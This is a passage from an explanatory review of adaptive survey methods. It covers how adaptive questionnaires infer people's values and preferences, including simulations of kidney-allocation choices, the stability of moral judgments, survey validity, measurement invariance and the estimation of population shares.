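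Tang and colleagues used this to design a selection rule that favors informative questions that resemble the targets and are likely to make the errors cancel. It predicted better than standard adaptive selection and random selection in three simulated tasks: fitting a curve, locating sources of sound, and timing blood samples after a drug dose. In the last two, it also chose the most lopsided samples of any method, so resembling the targets can't be the whole explanation for its better predictions. The rule has settings that someone must tune, and it would need testing on survey answers before anyone relied on it for surveys.

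### Simulated moral preferences

Keswani and colleagues examined what happens when people's moral preferences break the assumptions of adaptive methods. They simulated people choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had 3 to 15 features, such as years on the waiting list, scored from 1 to 10. A simulated person normally gave each feature a weight, added up the weighted scores and chose the patient with the higher total.

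The system asked between 5 and 50 of these questions and fitted a set of weights to the answers. The researchers measured how often it predicted the person's choice in 1,000 new pairs, averaging over 50 simulated people in each setting. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. The Bayesian method asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The boundary method asks about the pair that the current weights rate as most nearly equal. When all the assumptions held, both adaptive methods beat random questions in every case. The table describes what happened when one assumption failed.

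| What went wrong | Where adaptive questions won | Where they tied or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change once, partway through | Bayesian method, with 5 features; both methods, if the change is small | Both methods, with 10 features and a drastic change after question 20 or 30 |
| People use if-then rules instead of points | Bayesian method, narrowly, with many features | Both methods, with few features |
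| The weight of one feature depends on another | Both methods, if there are few such links | Both methods, if there are many |
| People use features hidden from the system | Both methods, if few are hidden | The lead shrinks as more are hidden |
| Noise in the response | Bayesian method, even with a lot of noise | Boundary method, with a lot of noise |
| Noise in the preferences themselves | Only with very little noise | Both methods, at almost every other level |

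People's preferences changed in several ways. For example, they dropped all features but the most important one, went from one feature to all of them, or switched to completely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered quickly. If people dropped all but their top feature after 10 questions, it was ahead of random questions again within another 10. After a switch to new weights, recovery took up to 20 questions. With ten features and a later change, both adaptive methods could remain level with or behind random questions up to the fiftieth question. They were still choosing questions based on answers that no longer reflected the person's preferences.

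With response noise, a person's weights stay the same, but her choice depends on the difference between the two totals plus a random amount. This mostly affects close calls. At a fairly high level of response noise, the Bayesian method was ahead after only 20 questions. With preference noise, her weights vary slightly at random from question to question.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that the source of the noise matters, but some of the difference between the last two rows may come from the amount of noise instead. Preference noise randomly changes the weights, and those changes are multiplied by the differences between patients, which are large because the features run from 1 to 10. For a typical random pair, the same noise setting disturbs the choice about four times as much under preference noise as under response noise.

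Problems like the simulated ones do occur in real people. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated kidney choices over up to ten sessions, and participants' answers to some of them varied noticeably. But this doesn't show how often real people's preferences change as drastically as the simulated ones, and the simulation results depend heavily on that.

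Random questions are also a weak baseline. Keswani and colleagues suggest comparing adaptive methods with a fixed set of questions that worked well for earlier people, though they did not do this themselves. They also call for experiments in which people answer both adaptive and random questions. The tests on WorldValuesBench and OpinionQA only replayed old survey answers, so they can't show whether a respondent's views would have shifted as she answered.

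### What can be done about it

One remedy is to make the probabilities less extreme. In the example with two groups, taking the square roots of 90% and 10% and rescaling gives 75% and 25%. After three "yes" answers, the probability that the respondent is in the first group is then 96.4% instead of 99.9%, and the log loss on the fourth question falls from 0.83 to 0.64, almost as low as with the right table. On WorldValuesBench, the greedy system also did better with a probability of 70% on each persona's most likely answer than with 90%, but softening the language model's original probabilities made its predictions worse. Choosing the right amount of softening requires testing on real respondents.

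In their straight-line simulations, Sloman and colleagues found that softening helped because the system drew weaker conclusions from the answers, and hardly at all because it asked better questions. Assuming ten times as much noise removed the bias almost entirely, even when they kept the questions the system had chosen under the original assumption.

A system could also include a "none of these" group for people who fit no other. Suppose we add one to the two-group example and give it a prior of 5% and a 50% chance of "yes" on every question. If a respondent gives three "yes" and three "no" answers, the probability that she belongs to this group rises to 53%. If she says yes three times in a row, it falls to 2%, so the extra group has little effect on the results for people who fit the model. Knowing that someone belongs to this group doesn't help much in predicting her answers, but a high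 probability that she does is a sign that her profile is unreliable.

This remedy needs more than a few answers, and it detects only people whose answers look inconsistent. The secular choir singer's answers fit a traditional believer perfectly, so adding the extra group would not have identified her. If the real problem is that the table's figures are too extreme, the extra group would also wrongly include many people who do belong to one of the two groups, since mixed answers are common when the true figures are 70% and 30%.

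Adding some random questions can supply the missing evidence. Sloman and colleagues recommend including exploratory questions alongside the most informative ones. This should make results only slightly worse on data like WorldValuesBench, where even five random questions did almost as well as five chosen greedily. One random question is unlikely to correct an individual's profile, but the answers from many people let researchers check the model. If 10,000 respondents each answered one question drawn at random from the bank of 86, researchers would have about 116 of these answers per question. In the church example, some would be churchgoers' answers about God.

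Researchers can also check whether the answers are more surprising than the model predicts. The system computes a probability for every answer before it asks each question, so comparing these with the replies takes little extra work. In the example with two groups, the system's table implies that 82% of people will give the same answer to the second question as to the first. Only 58% do, and a hundred respondents would be enough to reveal the problem. The check is much weaker for one person with five answers, because an unusual reply may be only a slip. It also works best on questions the system asks often, so it is more useful when the system chooses some questions at random.

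Refitting the prior on real respondents, as Wang, Wu and Zeevi did, corrects the estimated sizes of the groups. In the town where the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, it would lower the respondent's probability of belonging to B from 79% to the correct 63%. But new weights can't add a missing group or change what each persona is likely to answer. To correct the answer probabilities, researchers need data from people who have answered the whole question bank or random parts of it. Records from an adaptive questionnaire are a poor substitute because they contain only answers to questions chosen using the old model.

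## Whether the answers measure values

A system can predict a respondent's answers well and still be wrong about her. Suppose 60 of 100 people voted in the last election but, because voting is respectable, 90 say they did. A system that gives each of them a 90% chance of saying yes is perfectly calibrated, and its log loss of 0.33 is the best possible without knowing more about the individuals. But anyone who reads its predictions as a measure of voting will overestimate turnout by 30 percentage points.

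Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts an outcome that someone can later count, such as a candidate's votes. A measurement needs a construct, something that exists and comes in amounts. Recht notes that many experts think they can forecast an election without talking to voters, using the president's approval rating, economic growth and incumbency. Such a forecast might be very accurate, but it would not measure anyone's opinion.

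By this standard, a respondent's eighty-five predicted answers are forecasts, and researchers can check them by asking her the questions. They have no similar way to check an estimate of how much she values fairness.

One reply is that if values are just "systematic preferences", as one definition has it, then a system that reliably predicts a person's choices has captured her values. This is more convincing for choices in general than for questionnaire answers, because respondents give up nothing by ticking a box. The tests on WorldValuesBench and OpinionQA also only compared predicted answers with other answers from the same survey.

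### Kinds of validity

Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a questionnaire is valid. Content validity means the questions cover the whole subject, so a questionnaire on religion shouldn't ask only about attending services. Criterion validity means the results predict something outside the questionnaire, such as how people vote. Construct validity means the results relate to other measurements as expected if the questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. *Survey and Response Quality* traces construct validity to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, and pairs it with a test that Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959.

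For Campbell and Fiske's test, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods. They might measure religiosity and generosity, each by questionnaire and by observing behavior. The questionnaire score for religiosity should correlate more strongly with observed religiosity than with the questionnaire score for generosity. If it doesn't, the scores may mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

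Log loss on held-out survey answers can't show whether the answers measure values, because the known answers and the ones being predicted are collected the same way. If a respondent calls everything "very important", her unasked answers are easy to predict, and the system scores well by predicting that habit. The effect may be modest, since general tendencies of this kind made up only about a tenth of the stable variation in the Twin-2K-500 survey. But other shared influences, such as a wish to look tolerant, may affect only some questions.

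To conclude from a respondent's answers that she holds certain values, a researcher needs four premises:

1. She has a stable attitude.
2. The question brings that attitude to mind.
3. Her answer reports it.
4. The attitude expresses a value.

### People without attitudes

In 1964, Converse challenged the first premise in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He used interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from coin flips. Party loyalty was far more stable.

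People's first answers generally predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have been better predictors. Converse inferred that some people have a firm opinion and keep it, while the rest answer at random. If a share *s* of the population has a firm opinion and everyone else flips a fair coin, the proportion who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. For this to equal 13/20, *s* must be 30%.

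This model fitted the answers almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the answers to the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had truly changed their minds.

Another explanation is that everyone has an opinion but the questions measure it badly. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply based on the same interviews, rejected Converse's thesis partly because a person can have an attitude and still vary in how she answers. The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose opinion is evenly divided and everyone gives the answer matching her real opinion about 77% of the time. Then 65% of people will take the same side twice and 47.5% three times, which is also what Converse's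 model predicts with *s* at 30%. A fourth interview would separate the two only slightly, since 38.8% would take the same side every time in Converse's model and 36.1% in the other.

Converse found that people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it, and that this stability began to approach that of party loyalty. The same question wording therefore worked reasonably well for people who cared about the subject.

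If an adaptive questionnaire forces everyone to choose, some profiles will be based partly on random answers. It could offer a "no opinion" option, or first ask whether the respondent has thought about the issue. The "none of these" group, whose members have a 50% chance of answering "yes" to each question, resembles Converse's random answerers, but five answers are too few to identify them reliably.

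### Asking the same moral question again

Moral judgments can change within about a week, though they might still be more stable than opinions on housing policy. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. About a week later, the same people judged the dilemmas again with the characters' names changed. On average, 49% moved at least one point on a seven-point scale and 14% switched sides. More than half switched sides on at least one dilemma.

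Two other studies asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. The larger experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* followed 52 people for up to ten sessions and included both contested cases and cases where nearly everyone agreed.

| Study | Repeated question | How often answers changed |
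|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Sacrificing one person to save five | 14% switched sides after a week |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney choices, from easy to hard | 6–20% of the time |
| *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* | Contested kidney choices | 12–14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice |
| *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* | Uncontested kidney choices | 1% or less differed |

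These rates are not directly comparable, because the study of dilemmas compares answers from two occasions, while the kidney studies compare each answer with the one the person gave most often. Given the published averages and the spread between people, a rate of 12–14% implies that two answers from the same person to a contested case would differ about one time in five.

Changed answers would be less worrying if people had good reasons for them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by bringing participants back for a third round, since a considered change of mind should last. People who had changed their answer to a dilemma were more likely than others to change it again. About 16% of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they made fewer than a fifth of the switches.

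Dilemmas about killing one person to save five are unusually hard, so people's answers to them might change more over time than their answers to other moral questions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared these dilemmas with the statements in two standard questionnaires about morality and found that answers to both were similarly stable.

The kidney studies found that people are less consistent when a choice is close. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people took longer over a contested case when they went against their usual choice, so haste probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. The near-perfect consistency on uncontested cases shows that people have some stable moral preferences. But an adaptive system that selects close choices will tend to include the questions that people answer least consistently.

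The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible kidney choices, compared with 73% for models of two different people. This comparison understates individuals' consistency, because the models of different people used the answers from all their sessions and so contained less noise. For a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions agreed on 89% of choices. About half of the disagreement within a person may therefore come from fitting a model to only 60 answers.

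In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the most consistent participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired, and their choices alone can't show which. An AI system meant to follow their preferences should use their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second. Inconsistent participants were also harder to predict. Models fitted to each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent.

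Researchers disagree about what this instability implies about values. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, people whose values guide their judgments should at least judge the same case the same way twice. The earlier simulation study by Keswani and colleagues cites the opposing view, that people have generally stable values but apply them inconsistently. For example, someone's concern for fairness and for saving lives may stay the same from day to day, while the weight they give each in their judgments varies. If this view is right, a questionnaire should average over many cases, which is difficult with only five questions.

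### Answers made on the spot

The second premise assumes that attitudes are stored in the mind and that a question can retrieve them. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people instead hold a mixture of partly conflicting considerations about an issue, and answer an interviewer's question using whichever ones come to mind. This explains how someone can give different answers to the same question without being ignorant or changing her mind.

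Suppose a respondent has ten considerations about government aid to the poor, six in favor and four against. Each time she is asked whether she supports it, three of them come to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. She will say yes two-thirds of the time, and her answers on two occasions will match only 56% of the time. If nine considerations were in favor and one against, she would always say yes.

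On this theory, her attitude is the balance of her considerations, and a single answer reflects only a small sample of them. A system that gives "yes" a probability of 67% has therefore measured her ambivalence exactly. But its average log loss will be 0.64, hardly better than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. The system thus measures her attitude well but predicts her answers poorly, the reverse of the voting example.

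If people do have a stable mixture of considerations, researchers can learn about it by asking several related questions and averaging the answers. But *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies with 719 participants in total that people's ranking of two actions can reverse when researchers ask for it in a different but logically equivalent way. Averaging doesn't solve this, because each way of asking may produce its own stable ranking.

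### What changes when the questions adapt

Earlier questions also affect what comes to mind. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it came after a question about whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, 73% said yes, presumably because they felt both sides should follow the same rule.

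A fixed short form asks everyone the questions in the same order, so any order effect is at least similar for all respondents. Random ordering spreads the effect across people as noise. In an adaptive questionnaire, the order depends on people's earlier answers, so order effects can create false differences between groups. In the running example, the system asks question 3 immediately after a "yes" to question 1, but asks question 2 first after a "no". If question 2 makes people more likely to say yes to question 3, the system will overestimate agreement with question 3 among people who said no to question 1.

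The reference population usually answered the questions in yet another order, that of the original survey. The table may correctly show that 90% of group B said yes to question 3 in that survey, but the figure could be different when question 3 comes second. Researchers could estimate the size of the problem by giving some respondents the same questions in random order and comparing the answers.

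An adaptive system may also base people's profiles on different questions. Two women might each have an 80% predicted chance of supporting legal abortion, one based on her answers about religion and the other on her answers about political parties. The equal percentages don't mean that they gave similar evidence of their views. Similarly, when students answer different questions on an educational test, comparing their scores is fair only if the model describes every question correctly for both students. Asking all respondents a few identical questions would allow some direct comparisons, but would leave fewer questions to choose adaptively.

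Respondents may also try to work out the purpose of the questions. In the church example, the woman who sang in the choir said that she attended services weekly, and the system immediately asked whether church teaching should change. She could easily conclude that it had classified her as a believer, and change her later answers to fit or contradict that label. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) cites somewhat reassuring experiments by Mummolo and Peterson, in which people rarely changed their answers to support the researchers' hypothesis. But an adaptive questionnaire gives respondents more to react to, because the choice of follow-up question can show how the system interpreted their last answer.

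### Answers as acts

*How We Do Things with Surveys* mainly challenges the third premise, that an answer reports an attitude. The paper applies speech act theory, a branch of philosophy about what people do with words besides describing the world. A respondent may use an answer to support her party, annoy a researcher she thinks is biased, or show what kind of person she is. In one example, a committed citizen has an accident on the way to the polls and doesn't get to vote. If she tells a survey that she voted, her answer is false, but it may reflect her sense of civic duty better than the truth would.

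Political loyalty is a common motive of this kind. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Understanding Survey Response*, by Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, treats choosing an answer as a decision in which sincerity competes with other motives, notably partisan identity. If a respondent says the economy is doing badly because she opposes the party in power, her answer reveals her party loyalty more clearly than her view of the economy.

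Even according to the speech act paper, the most important thing respondents do is almost certainly to report what is in their minds. But the exceptions are a particular problem for a system trained to predict answers. Partisan answers are highly predictable from other partisan answers, so the system may score best on questions where people are mainly expressing loyalty. This is harmless if the profile is meant to forecast what people will tell a pollster, but an AI system that uses it to decide what people want could mistake expressions of loyalty for considered preferences.

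### Comparing countries

WorldValuesBench draws on the World Values Survey, which researchers often use to compare countries. Such comparisons require measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same position on the underlying scale have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever country they live in. In the two-parameter formula of item response theory, d (which sets how popular "yes" is) and a (how sharply the question separates people) must therefore be the same in every country.

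Suppose the scale is religiosity and the question is whether God is important in the respondent's life. In one country a is 1 and d is 0, so a person at the middle of the scale says yes 50% of the time. In a second country a is also 1, but d is 1 because the translation is milder or because saying yes is polite. A person with the same religiosity says yes 73% of the time there. Someone who compares the raw answers will conclude that the second country is more religious.

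Researchers usually test for invariance in three stages:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country.
- Metric invariance also requires equal values of a. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how strongly religiosity goes with views on divorce.
- Scalar invariance requires equal values of d as well. Only then can they compare averages.

Values surveys often pass the first two stages and fail the third. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz reported in 2008 that the values questions in the European Social Survey supported comparisons of relationships across 20 countries, but comparisons of averages only within some subsets of those countries. In 2016 Alemán and Woods found that the main value scales of the World Values Survey were comparable only among a small number of rich democracies.

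Welzel and Inglehart, who had developed some of those scales, replied that strict invariance is the wrong test. They pointed out that country averages on the scales correlate with features of societies, such as democracy, as their theory predicts. Critics can accept these correlations and still doubt that two countries with the same score hold the same values.

Even without invariance, an adaptive system given each respondent's country can learn separate values of a and d for each country and predict answers well in both. Its results would still not show which country was more religious, because a higher rate of "yes" could come from a higher d or from more religious people. The persona system on WorldValuesBench used one table of answer probabilities for all countries, which assumes that people who match the same persona answer alike everywhere.

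### From an attitude to a value

The fourth premise can fail even when a respondent has a firm attitude and reports it honestly, because people hold the same attitude for different reasons. Converse describes interviews in which researchers asked members of a political elite whether federal aid to public schools, if Congress approved it, should go to segregated schools. Some insisted on answering no because they opposed federal aid to any school, whatever they thought of segregation. Counting their answers as support for racial equality would have been a mistake.

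Other answers can help to separate the two motives. Someone who opposes all federal aid to schools will probably also oppose federal spending on housing, while a supporter of racial equality will probably favor laws on fair hiring. Psychologists usually infer values this way, from a pattern across many questions that one value explains better than another. A latent group is defined only by a pattern of answers. Its members may all say no to aid for segregated schools for different reasons, and someone still has to decide which value, if any, the pattern expresses.

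AI alignment papers often leave this step out. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers and found that most did not define values and most used preferences instead. Even so, 90% treated values as measurable. About 53% treated them as static, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that some people change their moral choices within a week.

The reviewers began with four influential papers, mostly about training AI on human feedback, and then selected highly cited papers that referred to them, so it is unsurprising that preferences dominated. Two reviewers read each paper, and some of the figures are more reliable than others because their agreement varied by question. On whether a paper treated values as measurable, they agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a paper defined values at all, they agreed 75% of the time,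 with a kappa of 0.22. On whether it treated values as static, they agreed 51% of the time, with a kappa of 0.13, so the 53% figure is weak evidence.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

Suppose a system could predict everything a person would do in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it still could not work out what she wants from her behavior alone. They describe a person with two components. Her reward function *R* assigns a value to each action in each situation. Her planner *p* turns those wants into behavior and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behavior is then

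π = *p*(*R*).

For any behavior π and any reward function *R*, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that produces π whatever the person wants. Her behavior therefore can't rule out any reward function unless the system assumes something about her planner.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one that the shortest computer program can describe. They show that this doesn't help. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. Then

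(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

A person who pursues her goals fairly competently behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and fails in a perfectly systematic way. The second description is barely longer than the first. Two other very simple descriptions also fit her behavior. In one, she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. In the other, she wants nothing and acts without purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic description will be more complex than these absurd ones because it has to specify many particular goals and biases.

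People nevertheless understand each other's wishes reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which the paper calls normative assumptions. The result shows that a system needs such assumptions before it can infer values, not that values are unknowable.

Answering a question is also behavior, so the result applies to questionnaires. Suppose a respondent agrees that parents should be strict with their children. She may believe it, or she may agree with whatever she reads. Survey researchers often check by including an opposite statement, such as "Parents should be lenient." If she agrees with both, they usually conclude that she has a habit of agreeing. That conclusion is sensible, but it assumes that people rarely hold contradictory views sincerely. Asking her another question wouldn't remove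 the need for an assumption, because her answer would be open to the same doubt.

The prediction methods covered so far avoid the problem by not distinguishing between what people want and how they err. Asking more questions averages out random errors, but a persistent bias, such as a habit of agreeing, becomes part of the profile and makes its predictions more accurate.

A designer could show the respondent her profile and let her correct it. For kidney choices, *Moral Change or Noise?* similarly suggests pointing out people's inconsistent answers and asking for their reasons. This could reveal misunderstandings that no prediction score would detect. However, Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own values also change with things as trivial as question order. Accepting the respondent's corrections means assuming that her considered view of herself is more reliable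 than her first answers. That is probably a good assumption, but the designer has to make it before the system can learn from them.

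## From individual profiles to a picture of the population

A system can misjudge many individuals and still describe the population correctly if its mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose half of a population supports a policy, and a system guesses each person's view correctly only 60% of the time. If it mistakes supporters for opponents as often as the reverse, it will still report about 50% support. A second system is right about 95% of people but errs only by counting supporters as opponents, so it will report 45%. The first system is therefore better for a poll, even though the second is much better for advising one person.

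### Counting labels and averaging probabilities

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a population. On one question, 70% of the minority and 40% of the majority say yes, which comes to 46% of everyone. A system has these figures and each person's answer to this question alone. Someone who says yes has a 30% chance of belonging to the minority (0.14 ÷ 0.46), and someone who says no has an 11% chance (0.06 ÷ 0.54). The majority is more likely either way, so if the system assigns each respondent to the most likely group, it will put everyone in the majority and report that there is no minority.

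Averaging the probabilities gives the right answer:

0.46 × 0.304 + 0.54 × 0.111 = 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20.

The system still can't identify a single member of the minority with any confidence, but it knows how many there are.

Asking more questions improves the labels slowly. With five such questions, anyone who says yes at least four times is most likely in the minority. That rule labels 17.5% of people as minority members, close to the true 20%, but it misses 47% of the real minority, and 40% of the people it labels as minority members belong to the majority. The total is nearly right because the two kinds of mistake happen to be similar in number. If the minority doubled to 40% of the population and the scoring rule stayed the same, the labelled share would rise only to 26%. Any short form with fixed scoring, including the four-question version of the Six Americas, can understate changes in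 this way.

The same problem is worse on a continuous scale. Suppose people's views are normally distributed, so that about 16% are more than one standard deviation above the average. A system predicts each person's position and explains 15% of the variation, as the regression on 500 answers did. Its predictions will cluster near the average, and only 0.5% will pass that mark. A researcher who counted those predictions would conclude that almost nobody holds strong views. She should instead add up each person's probability of being past the mark.

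Averaging works only if the answer rates and the prior are right. If the system's prior for the minority is 10%, perhaps from an old survey, the average after one question will be 10.3%, because a single answer is too weak as evidence to move the estimate far from the prior.

### Estimating the shares

With many respondents, the system can replace a wrong prior. In the example, 46% of people say yes, which is a fifth of the way from the majority's 40% to the minority's 70%. The minority must therefore be a fifth of the population.

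Expectation-maximization, the procedure that fits latent class models, does the same thing when there are many questions and groups. Here the answer rates stay fixed, and each round only replaces each group's share with the respondents' average probability of belonging to it. In the example, with five questions per person and a first guess of 10%, the first three rounds give estimates of 12.0%, 13.7% and 15.2%. The estimates pass 19% within ten rounds and settle at 20%.

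Respondents don't have to answer the same questions, because the formula uses only the answers each person gave. Unlike raw percentages, it also accounts for adaptive selection, provided the system chose each question using only that person's earlier answers. In the running example with groups A, B and C, an adaptive system asks question 3 second only if the respondent said yes to question 1. About 35% of those people say yes to question 3, compared with 47% of the whole population, so the raw percentage would be 12 points too low.

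A researcher who needs only population shares can ask more people instead of asking each person more questions. If 1,000 people each answer one question in the minority example, the estimate of 20% has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 5.3 percentage points. If they each answer five, it falls to 2.4 points. Asking 5,000 people one question each gives about the same error, 2.3 points, but their answers would give almost no information about which group each person belongs to.

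This requires answer rates from another source, such as a long survey. One answer per person can't supply them, since a 46% "yes" rate would also fit a population with 60% in a group that says yes half the time and 40% in one that says yes 40% of the time. Small errors in the rates can also cause large errors in the estimated group sizes. If the majority says yes 43% of the time but the system assumes 40%, it will estimate the minority's share as 28% instead of 20%. Adding respondents will make the system more confident in that estimate without correcting it. The persona method is vulnerable to such errors because its answer rates are a language model's guesses.

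### Who takes the questionnaire

All these calculations describe only the people who answered. If members of the minority are half as likely as others to take part, they will make up 11% of the respondents. Expectation-maximization will correctly estimate that share, and better questions will make the estimate more precise, but the answers won't show that anyone is missing.

Pollsters usually deal with this by weighting. If too few young people reply, each young respondent counts for more. That works when the young people who reply have the same views as those who don't, but not when people stay away because of their views, for example if those who distrust institutions also avoid surveys. An adaptive questionnaire can add to the problem by making people quit, as informative questions did in the Facebook experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If the people who quit over an early question about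 abortion have distinctive views on it, the share of finishers who hold each view won't match the share in the population.

Online polls that anyone can join also attract fake respondents. Dimock (2026) reports in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that bot farms and people answering for money are getting harder to remove, and that they particularly affect estimates for Hispanic adults and young people. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compares three remedies on a November 2024 survey: trap questions, an automated screening service, and matching respondents to the voter file. The first two improved data quality somewhat, but all three modestly increased the poll's overestimate of Democratic support. Removing bad answers evidently doesn't bring in people who never took the survey, and it can remove errors that happened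 to cancel others.

### Loss aversion among students and the public

Behavioral economists have long held that most people are loss averse, meaning a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured loss aversion using adaptive questions with real money at stake, in three representative surveys of about 3,000 Americans in total. Roughly half the respondents were loss tolerant, meaning they would accept some gambles that lose money on average.

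The surveys used Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE), which describes each person with two numbers, ρ and λ. A person values winning *x* dollars at *x*^ρ, where ρ measures their attitude to risk, and losing *x* dollars at −λ*x*^ρ. They are loss averse if λ is above 1 and loss tolerant if it is below 1. After each choice between two options, DOSE updates its probabilities for the possible values of both numbers and uses them to select the next pair of options.

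In one choice, respondents could take nothing or accept a gamble with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. If ρ is 1, only someone with λ below 0.83 should accept. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, 60% accepted the gamble, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists had predicted 31% for the students, close to the actual figure, but only 30% for the general public.

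When no loss was possible, only 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, although the gamble is worth $7.50 on average. The public's choices therefore don't reflect a general love of gambling, which is why the system needs several kinds of question. Gambles with no losses provide evidence about ρ, and the system can then use mixed gambles to estimate λ.

| Sample | Share who were loss tolerant |
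|---|---|
| Three surveys of the US public | 57%, 47%, 55% |
| Students, in corresponding surveys | 32%, 22%, 16% |
| Average of eleven other studies | 33% |

The adaptive questions helped make this finding possible. An earlier survey of a general population offered people 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so it could not have identified strong loss tolerance. DOSE started from a prior that assumed considerable loss aversion, but it could offer gambles that lost money on average to anyone whose choices suggested loss tolerance. Uncertainty in the estimates should have pulled them towards the prior, so it probably led to an undercount of loss-tolerant people rather than an overcount.

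But the sample mattered more than the method. Traditional questions gave similar shares in the same surveys and also showed the difference between students and the public. Among the 138 members of the public who were under 35 and had a college education, 31% were loss tolerant, the same share as among the students. Asking students better questions would therefore still have suggested that most people are loss averse. Chapman and colleagues think the most straightforward reason earlier studies missed the pattern is that they relied on student samples.

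Nobody has an independent record of anyone's λ, so researchers have to judge the accuracy of the individual estimates indirectly. One sample of 2,000 people took the survey twice, six months apart. Their estimates of λ were as stable as DOSE's estimates of risk aversion and patience, and more stable than traditional measures of risk aversion. The estimates also correlated with behavior outside the survey. Loss-tolerant people reported more gambling, more of their assets in stocks and more financial shocks, which measures of risk aversion mostly failed to predict. This is better evidence of validity than exists for most values questionnaires, though the respondents reported the behavior themselves.

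### Choosing the people as well as the questions

If population estimates depend heavily on who answers, a system could choose its respondents as carefully as its questions. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that chooses both. Its two parts are trained on data from people who have already answered many questions.

The first part is a language model that predicts a person's next answer from her earlier ones, as in the system by Wang, Zollo and colleagues. The second is a graph neural network, which learns from a web of connections. The web links each person to her background characteristics, such as "age 18–29", and to every answer she has given. During training, the researchers hide some of the links between people and answers, and the network learns to restore them.

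For a new population, the system at first knows only people's backgrounds. Each round then has four steps:

1. The language model computes each candidate question's expected information gain about each person's target answers. The system adds up these gains over the whole population and picks the question with the highest total.
2. It sorts people into clusters according to how similar the network considers them, and puts the question to the person at the center of each cluster. If it can afford 100 people, it makes 100 clusters.
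3. It adds their answers to the web, and the network fills in an answer for everyone else.
4. It adds both the real and the filled-in answers to people's records and starts the next round.

Ding and colleagues tested this on the Cooperative Election Study (a large survey of American voters), OpinionQA and Twin-2K-500. They trained the system on people from the South and tested it on people from the West, which reasonably approximates using it in a new place. Each trial had 20 candidate questions and five targets, and the system could ask 10%, 30% or 50% of people in each round.

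The system beat the alternatives on all three datasets. On the election study, with 10% of people answering in each round, it predicted target answers 17.1% better than the best alternative after one round and 12.6% better after four. These gains are relative, so if the best alternative was right 40% of the time, a 12.6% gain would mean the system was right about 45% of the time. That is still a good result, since four rounds collect an average of only 0.4 real answers per person.

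Filling in answers through the network helped a lot, since accuracy improved only modestly from round to round without it. Having the language model fill in missing answers separately for each person did not reliably help, so the links between people seem to matter. Planning several questions ahead added almost nothing overall, in contrast to the results of Wang, Zollo and colleagues.

Filling in an answer assumes that a person would reply like others with a similar background and similar earlier answers. The filled-in answer enters her record as though she had given it herself, but the network derived it from data the system already had, so using it as new evidence about her is like counting a reworded question twice. Filled-in answers can also make estimates for the population look more precise than they are. If 60 of 100 people say yes, the standard error of the 60% is 4.9 points. If the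 system fills in the same proportion for 900 others and treats all 1,000 answers as real, the standard error appears to be 1.5 points. And if it always fills in the most likely answer, small minorities will disappear, as they did from the labels.

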